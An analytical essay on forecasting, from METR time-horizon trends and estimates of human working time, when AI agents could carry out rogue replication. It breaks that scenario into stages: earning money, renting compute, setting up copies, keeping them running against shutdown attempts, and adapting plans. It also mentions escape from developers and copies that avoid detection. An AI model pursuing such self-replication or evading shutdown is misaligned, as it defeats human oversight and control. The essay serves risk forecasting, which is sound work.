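# Estimating when AI agents could carry out a catastrophe scenario, from task lengths and time-horizon trends

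## The method and the measurement it rests on

Some forecasters try to estimate when AI agents (AI models with tools that let them act over many steps on a computer) could carry out a catastrophe scenario. They first estimate how long skilled people would need for the work involved, then when agents will be able to complete work of that length. Since 2019, the length of software task that the best agents can complete has grown roughly exponentially. If a scenario needs tasks that would take experts a month, a forecaster can extend this trend to find when it reaches a month.

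Most of the measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The paper already considers dangerous uses, listing self-replication and adaptation outside human control among the complex actions that sufficiently capable AIs could perform. An agent in that scenario would have to keep itself running, pay for computers and set up working copies without its developer's help. One can at least try to estimate how long each of these tasks would take a person.

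### Timing people, then agents

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks the agent completes at a given success rate, 50% unless otherwise stated. Human working time is the number of hours a skilled person would spend actively working on a task, excluding time spent waiting.

METR measures an agent's time horizon with a task suite, a fixed set of test tasks. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor,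 with a thirtyfold improvement as the target.

METR then pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks, and times them. For the 2025 paper, they made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. David Rein, a co-author, said on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team chose this method because some people take far longer than others, and it did not want the slowest to dominate the estimate.

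The calculation excludes baseliners' failed attempts, although only 286 of their 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and relied on its researchers' estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found that counting the failed attempts raises agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time, which is how many months the best agents' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The estimated pace of growth therefore looks considerably more reliable than any single agent's estimated horizon.

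Next, each agent attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the 2025 paper. METR marks every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark is the score the baseliners were aiming for or, on a group of eight-hour research problems, the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. "Success" means something like the work of a competent professional, and a run that gets most of the way to that standard counts as a failure.

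### The success curve

Each agent now has a success rate on each task, and the rate falls as the human time rises. Kwa and colleagues describe the fall with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$p_{\text{success}}(\text{agent}, \text{task}) = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the probability that the agent completes the task, $t_{\text{task}}$ is the task's length in human time, worked out as above, and $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's time horizon. The slope of the success curve, $\beta_{\text{agent}}$, determines how much the agent's odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into a probability. For each agent, METR finds the values of $h_{\text{agent}}$ and $\beta_{\text{agent}}$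 that best fit the task lengths and the results of the runs.

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the agent has an even chance. That is the whole meaning of a 50% horizon. For other lengths it is easier to think in odds. With natural logarithms, the formula is equivalent to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

If an agent has a horizon of eight hours and, for simplicity, a slope of 1, its odds of success on a 16-hour task are 1 to 2, so it succeeds a third of the time. It succeeds one time in five on a 32-hour task and eight times in nine on a one-hour task. Because the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, an agent can sometimes complete tasks well beyond its horizon and sometimes fail at tasks far below it. This matters if the scenario requires only one success.

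Only the ratio of $h$ to $t$ enters the formula, so it treats the step from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without this assumption. They found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. An agent whose horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon went from 30 minutes to five hours. This is fairly reassuring about using the formula in catastrophe forecasts, which concern tasks far longer than half an hour.

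The measurement would be more reassuring if there were more long tasks to check it against. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since presented new measurements for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the tasks behind them would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, though those lengths are estimates.

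### Why measure difficulty in time at all

Models start near zero on an ordinary AI test and improve until they approach full marks, after which the test can no longer distinguish them. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts models from 2019 and 2026 on a single scale. Human time is also useful, Rein told AXRP, because models can answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can, yet have stumbled over errands that almost anyone could finish, and a test of rare knowledge doesn't show that gap. By timing people who already have the relevant expertise, METR tries to factor expertise out and measure something closer to the number of steps an agent can string together.

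The interviewer, Daniel Filan, questioned whether task length fully captures difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation if you know how. The second is surely harder in some sense, but the two are equal on METR's scale. Rein agreed that the measure works this way, and called the link between task length and agency an open area. If a step in a catastrophe scenario depends on rare skill rather than long effort, its human working time will understate how hard it is for an agent that lacks the skill, and overstate it for an agent that has read the entire literature.

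### What a horizon is not

An eight-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended, though people often read it that way. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a day's human work in a few hours, but an agent could also run for a week and achieve very little.

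An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that one can hand over every task shorter than eight hours. A 50% chance of success is too low for most purposes, and a main author of the 2025 paper pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The failures are also unevenly spread. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore less informative than it seems about whether an agent can do a particular two-hour job.

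Task length also depends on who is being timed. METR's baseliners start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would, and a specialist who had worked on the same system for years would often finish much sooner. Estimates of a scenario's working time have to assume the same kind of newcomer, or they won't be comparable to METR's measurements.

METR also has a rule for what counts as one task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. It reserves "long" for work that can't be split up so easily, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault. The rule makes a large difference for agents that copy themselves. Setting up one working copy on a rented computer may be a fairly long task, but setting up the next five hundred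 in the same way doesn't increase the time horizon the agent needs.

### From Cotra to the work month

The idea of a time horizon predates the measurements. In 2020, Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* tried to forecast when advanced AI would arrive from the computation needed to train it. A central unknown was how long a model would have to work on a task before anyone could judge the result. A model learning to write books, for example, may need to finish one before it gets useful feedback. Cotra tried horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplied the training computation by about a thousand. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with bringing "time horizons" into common use, but says its headline date, around the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

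Kwa and colleagues also cite Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, as an early discussion of similar concepts, though the connection is looser. Carlsmith asked how much computing power would suffice to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and thought $10^{15}$ operations per second would more likely than not be enough. Like METR's work, the two reports measure AI progress in human terms.

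The method derives most directly from Ngo (2023), *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and Ngo proposed replacing that single threshold with a scale. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do each one. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI can write short articles and sit exams, and a one-month AGI can found a startup, write a large application or make a new scientific discovery. Ngo expected task length to matter, reasoning that staying coherent over time is hard even for people and that longer tasks take a language model further from its training data.

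One commenter on the post doubted that all month-long tasks are equally hard for AI. AI might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which is a month's work, but language models might never manage a month of original engineering in which someone slowly builds up a new set of concepts. Ngo replied that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but would do so over a shorter period than one would expect without the framework. This disagreement has not been fully resolved, and it matters for any forecast that treats a scenario's tasks as comparable to METR's test tasks because they take equally long.

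METR's paper made Ngo's scale measurable but narrower. A t-AGI beats most experts given time *t* at most cognitive tasks, whereas an agent with a time horizon of *t* has an even chance of matching a competent professional at software tasks that take the professional that long.

Kwa and colleagues chose one work month, or 167 working hours, as the target horizon for their forecast, for two reasons. First, a one-month AGI, as Ngo defines it, would outdo people at tasks such as founding companies and making discoveries. Second, new employees finish onboarding and start to be useful after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn the background of a job as they do, and then take on work that depends on it. Kwa and colleagues added that they could not rule out that such a system, even at 50% reliability, would transform society, "potentially including the ability for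 catastrophic harm".

Neither reason fully justifies choosing a work month. The first depends on a claim about a much stronger kind of system, and according to a footnote in the paper, a one-month horizon on software is not one-month AGI. The second relies on onboarding time, which the paper's own source puts at anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. "Cannot rule out" is also not an estimate of how likely the harm is. The work month is best treated as a round figure for a horizon long enough to worry about. A forecast for a specific scenario should replace it with a required horizon, which is the horizon an agent would need, at a chosen success rate, for that scenario to be within its ability.

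### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the best agents have a horizon of $h_0$ today and the horizon doubles every $D$ months. After $m$ months it will be $h_0 \cdot 2^{m/D}$. Set this equal to the required horizon, solve for $m$, and the result is the trend date, the date on which the extended trend reaches what the scenario requires:

$$\text{trend date} = \text{today} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

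The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. For example, the required horizon might be one work month, or 167 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures that put the newest models at about a work week, taken here as 40 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The ratio is 167 ÷ 40, or about 4.2, which is 2.06 doublings. These take 7.4 months, so counting from early December 2026, the trend date is mid-July 2027. With the slower doubling time of seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, the trend date is February 2028.

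METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, so a forecaster who starts from a model that is several months old should count from its release rather than from today. Otherwise the trend date comes out too late.

Errors in the two horizons have a limited effect on the estimated date, because the date depends on their logarithms. If the required horizon is twice the estimate, the date moves back by one doubling time, here 3.6 months, and if it is ten times the estimate, by a year. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual baseliners would shift agents' horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by a little over four months.

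An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole estimated wait in proportion. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had this problem with a forecast she made in January 2026. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and growth of slightly less than two doublings a year pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. The work week that Faisal reported in November is close to her 80th percentile.

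A forecaster who wants a date for a real scenario, such as agents that sustain and copy themselves, has choices to make about every term in the formula and about what to add to the result. The steps run roughly in this order:

1. Decide which parts of the scenario one can sensibly describe in human working time.
2. Estimate how long skilled people would need for those parts, and derive a required horizon.
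3. Find the current horizon and the doubling time.
4. Choose the success rate that the scenario demands, and convert the horizon to match.
5. Adjust for messiness, the features of real work that test tasks mostly lack, such as unclear goals and active opponents.
6. Adjust for work outside software, where agents' horizons can be much longer or shorter.
7. Decide what shape the trend will take from here on, since a steady doubling time is itself an assumption.
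8. Add the calendar time that no amount of skill can shorten, such as waiting for a delivery or for another person's reply.

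## Deciding which parts of a scenario can be measured in working time

METR uses the term "rogue replication" for AI agents sustaining and copying themselves outside human control. In 2024 it published a threat model describing how this could lead to harm. In a November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined rogue replication as the ability of AI systems to acquire and keep the resources they need to operate without people, and to evade attempts to shut those resources down.

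Nobody can put a time on that as it stands, so a forecaster has to break it into stages. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by the group that became METR, lists the abilities involved as making money, turning money into computing power, installing the model on new systems and improving it, and noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, adds maintaining the copies once they are running. Together with METR's definition, this gives roughly five stages:

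1. Earn money.
2. Obtain computing power.
3. Set up working copies.
4. Keep the copies running, despite faults and attempts to shut them down.
5. Change plans when something stops working.

The 2023 paper deliberately left escape from the developer off the list, because someone might leak or steal the model, and then the agent would have nothing to escape from. A date for the five stages therefore assumes that the model is already outside the developer's control. A forecaster who thinks a leak or theft is unlikely should add escape as a sixth stage and estimate separately how long it would take.

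### What counts as one task

Adding up the estimated hours for each stage usually gives a required horizon that is far too high, because METR's definition of a single task excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces.

Two projects can need the same amount of work but require different time horizons. Translating 250 unrelated manuals, at a day each, takes 2,000 hours, or about a year for one person. Enough translators could finish them all in a day, so the required horizon is eight hours. Building one large program might also take 2,000 hours. Suppose a lead engineer spends 100 hours deciding how the parts should fit together and then making them fit, while other people write the parts in one-day pieces. Agents that can manage only one-day pieces could write the parts but couldn't do the lead's job, so this project's required horizon is 100 hours.

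If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a forecaster who adds up all 2,000 hours will date the second project about 16 months too late. A forecaster who times only the one-day pieces, leaving out planning and integration, will date it about 13 months too early. Both errors are larger than the change in date that would result from most disputes about how to measure the current horizon.

I would therefore time the longest stretch of work that nobody can hand over in checked pieces, including any coordination. This rule is not part of METR's definition, but it is consistent with it.

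Coordination here means planning the work, writing instructions, checking the results and combining them. Even the lead's 100 hours may be divided between engineers. If a written design would let another engineer take over after 60 hours, the longest stretch for one engineer is 60 hours.

Checking each piece matters because the chance of an error grows with the number of pieces. An agent that gets each of 240 pieces right 99% of the time will get all of them right only about 9% of the time. If someone can easily spot the failures, the agent can redo them, and the number of pieces stops being a problem. It is easy to check that a newly installed copy runs, but much harder to check that a plan for the next six months is sound, so planning tends to remain a single task.

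The rule also assumes that agents can't split work that people can't. Agents might be able to split more work than people can, because copies of an agent can pass each other a complete log of everything they did, which no human team manages, or less, because an agent may lose track of something that a person would remember.

The rule shortens some stages of rogue replication much more than others. Earning money splits well if the agent does unconnected freelance jobs, and the longest job then sets the requirement. It splits less well if the agent runs a business with regular customers, because it has to remember what each customer expects. Obtaining more computing power and setting up further copies are both mostly repetition after the first time.

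Keeping the copies running has no end point, so the total hours would be unlimited. It makes more sense to measure the time needed for the hardest single problem likely to come up. One candidate is setting up a language model service that withstands hardware failures, which METR's November 2025 report lists among hypothetical tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours.

Changing plans is probably the hardest stage to separate from the others. An agent can't detect that a strategy has failed unless it keeps track of what it has already tried, just as someone debugging a complex system needs to remember earlier fixes.

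### Work that no person has done

A forecaster can measure a task in working time only if somebody has done that task or a similar one. The table sorts the parts of the scenario by who has done them.

| Who has done it | Parts of the scenario | What a forecaster can time |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Earning money online, renting computers, installing a freely available model, keeping a few copies of it running | Skilled people's successful attempts |
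| Only organisations | Running a very large number of copies around the clock, training a better successor | The longest connected stretch of one person's work, including coordination |
| Nobody | Sustaining a population of AI copies, with no person in charge, against a determined effort to shut it down | Nothing directly |

The fourth stage appears in every row because which row it belongs in depends on its scale and on who is trying to stop it. One engineer can keep a few copies running if nobody tries to stop them.

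Total hours are a poor guide to the time horizon an agent would need to do an organisation's work. A company might put 50,000 hours of staff time into training a model, but those hours are split among many employees, often working at the same time. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labour, meaning work done one step after another. Kwa also warns that METR's test tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon would match an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone for three years, because no task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a person. The required horizon for an organisation's work is therefore uncertain even with exact records of who did what and for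 how long.

Work that nobody has done has no human working time to measure, because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts. Paying people to try and recording their failures wouldn't help much, since a failure may reveal little about how long the task is. Rein explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that baseliners also fail because they get bored, don't happen to know a particular tool, or quit early to move on to a task that pays a bonus.

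METR sometimes estimates a task's length without a successful attempt. In the suite of 228 tasks, 29% have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Rein gives the example of a task about defeating a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of files. Rein believed that METR had only estimated this task's length, but an expert could reason from published attacks on the original algorithm.

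In a 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry compared estimates of task length with the time people later took to complete the tasks, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A fourfold error shifts the date projected from the trend by two doublings, or about seven months. Nobody can check estimates this way for tasks that no human has ever done, and the errors there are presumably larger.

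It is usually best to break an unprecedented stage down further, until most of the pieces resemble something people have done. For example, a forecaster could time the work of administrators who keep a website online through a long attack, and then ask what is different for an agent. Administrators have colleagues, legal identities and an employer who pays the bills. If an agent has to find substitutes for these, the administrators' hours will understate the time it needs.

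Any stages that remain after that should get a probability rather than a number of hours. If the trend gives a 50% chance that agents can do all the timed stages by some date, and the forecaster thinks they would then have a 30% chance of managing the rest, the chance that they can carry out the whole scenario by that date is 15%. A forecaster who would rather not guess can leave the remaining stages out and present the result as a lower bound on the date. Both options are better than inventing a large number of hours. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, even a guess of ten work years gives a trend date only 32 months away, and that date would look as well founded as any other.

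Some parts of the scenario have no working time because no agent carries them out. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that copies that are better at earning money and avoiding detection will displace the others, as in natural selection. A forecaster who thinks this process is essential has to model it separately.

### Whether longer tasks are harder

These timings are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. That is plausible, because a longer task usually has more steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. Filan suggested other measures to Rein, including people's ratings of difficulty and the share of people who succeed. Rein said METR had looked at some alternatives to length but certainly not all of them.

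The most careful test so far is the October 2026 reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They gave each task its own difficulty score, based largely on which AIs solved it, and fitted a flexible curve from human time to difficulty, whereas METR's formula in effect requires a straight line. They then compared how well the two predicted results on groups of tasks held back from the fitting. The flexible curve did better on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be sure of.

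Nguyen and Fithian's results mostly support the method. Human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite. The improvement from the flexible curve comes largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two approaches nearly agree for the strongest AIs. They also do not dispute the exponential growth.

They are less reassuring about longer tasks. The suite stops at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the near-straight line must continue beyond that. If difficulty were flat between 40 and 400 hours, agents would cross that range almost at once, and a forecast that assumed a doubling every 3.6 months would be up to a year too late. If difficulty rose twice as fast there as before, the forecast would be a year too early. The scenario's hardest stages may well fall in this range.

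Length also leaves much of the variation between tasks unexplained. GPT-5, for example, either always succeeded or always failed at many two-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if length alone set the odds of success and each attempt were independent, an AI's repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of AI-task pairs. The actual figure is 83%, so something else about each task must matter a great deal.

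METR's staff had raised some of these points before October. In a January note, Kwa recommended a flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks, but said METR had too few to support one. In March, Barry tried several other curves. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which would delay a date projected from the trend by about two months. The results generally stayed within METR's published error ranges. Barry's flexible curves did not predict better than the standard formula. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because Barry fitted a separate curve for each AI, while they fitted one for all of them.

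Kwa's note also includes a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. These longer tasks are also the most similar to the stages of a catastrophe scenario.

Each job in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software work, has a price. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports no significant correlation between that price and the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, even though one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and so to be harder. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own tasks. It advised against calculating a horizon in dollars and recommended reporting the share of the available money that a model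 earns, or its plain success rate. In January 2026, Kwa wrote that he still didn't know the reason for the result, noting that price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours.

The finding would be stronger evidence against length if it were based on working time rather than price. A client may pay more because a job is urgent or because the result is valuable. Still, freelance work is one way an agent might earn money in the 2023 paper's account of replication, so the benchmark where the expected pattern failed is close to the scenario's first stage.

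METR found that a video's length is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR suspects that a longer video adds material to look through without adding many steps to the reasoning. If so, an hour of footage is like the 250 manuals, because its length comes from separable work.

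On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, length strongly predicts difficulty, but METR suspects that the hard problems are also harder in ways other than length. Length can therefore predict difficulty well in one set of tasks without causing it, and it may not predict as well in another. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming problems, finds METR's method useful for ranking models but cautions that the horizons depend on the people timed and the kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human completion time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

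In its comparison of benchmarks, METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. The average factor on METR's software tasks is about 1.8. A forecaster who has results from tasks that resemble a stage of the scenario can run the same check before converting the stage into hours. If the tasks fail the check, as priced freelance jobs seem to, the money agents actually earn is a better guide to that stage than any estimate of how long the work takes.

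## Estimating how long people would take

Next, the forecaster needs to estimate how many hours people would take to do each stretch of work that nobody can split up. The best way is to pay skilled people to do the work and time them. Failing that, the forecaster can look up how long comparable projects took, ask experts for an estimate, or reason by analogy from work that is only loosely similar. Most forecasts will need a mixture of these methods, because the longest and most unusual parts of a scenario are the most expensive to time.

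### Four ways to get the hours

Timed attempts are expensive. Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's salary, when they compare the cost of agents and people. At that rate, the 2,529 hours of attempts used for METR's 2025 suite would cost about $363,000. A forecaster who wants times from four successful attempts at a 100-hour stage, and expects half of all attempts to fail, would need to budget up to $115,000 for eight attempts.

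Timing one person on a task is only slightly more accurate than estimating how long the task takes. In the March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry compared the times of different people on the same task. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, compared with a factor of four for estimates. Timing becomes much more accurate than estimating only when several people do the same task. The table is based on Barry's figures for the spread and on the assumptions that people's errors are independent and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

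| Source of the hours | 80% of figures fall within a factor of | Shift in the trend date at the edge of that range |
|---|---|---|
| One timed attempt | 2.7 | 5.2 months |
| Two timed attempts | 2.0 | 3.7 months |
| Four timed attempts | 1.6 | 2.6 months |
| An estimate | 3.8 | 7.0 months |

A forecaster who can run only four attempts should therefore usually use them all on the stage that sets the required horizon, and estimate how long the other stages would take.

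Records of comparable projects, if they exist, are much cheaper to use. Timesheets and invoices show how long real work took, but they often include meetings and waiting, and they usually cover people who already knew the system. Abandoned projects may leave no record.

Recent records can also mislead because many professionals now work with AI. METR excluded attempts in which baseliners broke the rules by using AI tools, although it allowed such tools on its eight-hour research problems. A timesheet from 2026 may show how long the work took with an AI doing half of it, which would make the estimate of the required horizon too short. Records from before 2023 mostly avoid this problem.

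Expert estimates take an hour or two to make. Kwa and colleagues checked some of the estimates in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults that experts had sorted by how long each would take to fix. Four fixes that the experts expected to take under 15 minutes took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two that they expected to take between one and four hours took between two and three hours each. The experts had imagined an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. The baseliners lacked that experience, which probably explains much of the error on the short fixes. Six tasks are too few to show whether estimates are generally better for longer work.

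METR itself relies on estimates for most of its longer tasks. In January 2026, it expanded its task suite to create Time Horizon 1.1, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It also revised the human times for 26 of the 155 tasks it kept from the old suite.

Analogy is the weakest method, but it takes almost no effort. METR used a good version of it for some tasks that nobody had completed under test conditions, drawing on informal trial runs and similar tasks with measured times. A forecaster who compares looking after a population of AI copies to running a small web-hosting company is relying on a much looser analogy. It helps to find one familiar job that is surely easier than the stage and another that is surely harder, and to use the hours they take as the low and high estimates.

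With any of these methods, a time for the whole exercise is better than the sum of times for its steps, because it includes the work of connecting the steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds exercises called cyber ranges, in which an agent has to carry out a simulated attack on a computer network from start to finish. Timing skilled people on a range would give a single time for a long series of connected steps.

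For some work, agents have been tested directly, so a forecaster doesn't need to estimate how long a person would take. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models are able to do, not what the public versions would do. If a scenario includes a stage very similar to this range, the forecaster can treat it as already within agents' ability, however long it would take a person.

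### Whose hours

METR's baseliners are new to each task, which makes a large difference to how long they take. Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories took to fix some real issues, then had contractors try the same fixes. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Three fixes that took a maintainer five minutes took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes.

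Three AI models from 2024 also attempted the issues. They succeeded about as often as METR's other results predict for tasks that take as long as the contractors took, and less often than the maintainers' times would suggest. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models failed at it in about 30 runs. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but the result supports reading METR's time horizons as the time a newcomer would take.

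Suppose a specialist tells a forecaster that a stage would take 100 hours. If the time horizon is 40 hours in early December 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 100 hours in late April 2027. But if a newcomer would need five times as long as the specialist, the correct date is January 2028, and if a newcomer would need 18 times as long, it is late July 2028. Using the specialist's time instead of the newcomer's therefore makes the forecast 8 to 15 months too early. With a doubling time of seven months, the error is 16 to 29 months.

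That is probably an exaggeration for long tasks. In all four fixes, the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the codebase than a general slowness. Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 baseliner attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

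A newcomer has more to learn on a longer project, so the learning time will grow, but not necessarily in proportion to the project's length. If a newcomer to a 100-hour job needs another 100 hours to learn the system, the ratio is two and the error in the date is 3.6 months. A ratio of 18 would require 1,700 hours of learning, or about ten work months.

Agents don't quite match either group, because their general knowledge is closer to a specialist's but their knowledge of the particular system is a newcomer's or worse. The contractors sometimes lacked knowledge of the tools or statistics involved. The models had that knowledge but struggled with the wider context of the code.

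For rogue replication, it makes sense to estimate how long a newcomer would take, since an agent on rented computers would have no colleagues to ask and no history with the systems. The people best placed to make the estimate may work at AI companies and have done similar things many times. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Asking them how long they would need themselves therefore gives too low a figure, because they are more skilled and already know the work. It is better to ask them how long a competent contractor with about five years' experience (the average among METR's baseliners) would need, starting today and without help from AI.

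### Failed attempts and averages

METR's task lengths leave out everyone who failed, which on its longer tasks is often more than half of those who tried. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, after three and five hours, and two give up after six. METR would set the length at 3.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the other two would have finished eventually, the typical time is more than five hours.

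Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say the longer tasks may be harder than their ratings suggest. They left the failures out partly because working out how people's chance of success rises with time would take many more attempts. The failures also often had causes that don't apply to agents, such as boredom and a pay scheme that encouraged people to quit early. Kwa's January note mentions an alternative, survival analysis, which would treat an attempt abandoned after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours.

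Counting failed attempts raises the estimated task lengths, so it also lengthens the horizons of the agents that complete those tasks. The increase of 28 to 47% that ErnestScribbler found would bring the trend date forward by 1.3 to 2 months if the scenario's hours stayed the same. If the forecaster timed the scenario's stages from successful attempts only, as METR does with its tasks, those hours are too short as well, and the two errors largely cancel. If the forecaster's records include dead ends and abandoned versions, the date will come out too late, because the scenario's hours include failures and METR's horizons don't.

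I would count people's failures that an agent might share and leave out those due to boredom or the pay scheme. For example, many people who try to earn money online give up because nobody hires them, and an agent could have the same problem. Timing only the successful freelancers would make this stage of the scenario look easier than it is.

The failures also allow a direct comparison between agents and people. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their baseliners in the same way as for an agent. It was only about an hour and a half, although METR was paying people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because so many people had quit for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

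*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another reanalysis, measures the longest tasks on which an AI is at least as reliable as the human baseliners. It finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Some of that difference is simply mathematical. If agents and people both follow METR's logistic formula, with constant slopes, the length at which their success curves cross grows faster than the agents' own horizon by a factor of

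$$\frac{\beta_{\text{agent}}}{\beta_{\text{agent}}-\beta_{\text{people}}}$$

If people's odds of success fall half as steeply as agents' do, the crossing point doubles twice as fast as the horizon. As the two slopes become more alike, the ratio between these doubling rates grows without limit. The crossing point is a reasonable measure of when agents will outperform contractors, but a catastrophe scenario depends on whether agents can finish the work, which contractors' boredom doesn't affect.

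The choice of average has a smaller effect. In Kwa's note, the arithmetic mean of baseliners' times is about 25% above the geometric mean. METR prefers the geometric mean because it predicts agents' success better. Company records usually give arithmetic means, so a forecaster who compares them directly with METR's horizons will get a date about five weeks too late. Dividing the arithmetic mean by 1.25 is a crude but adequate correction.

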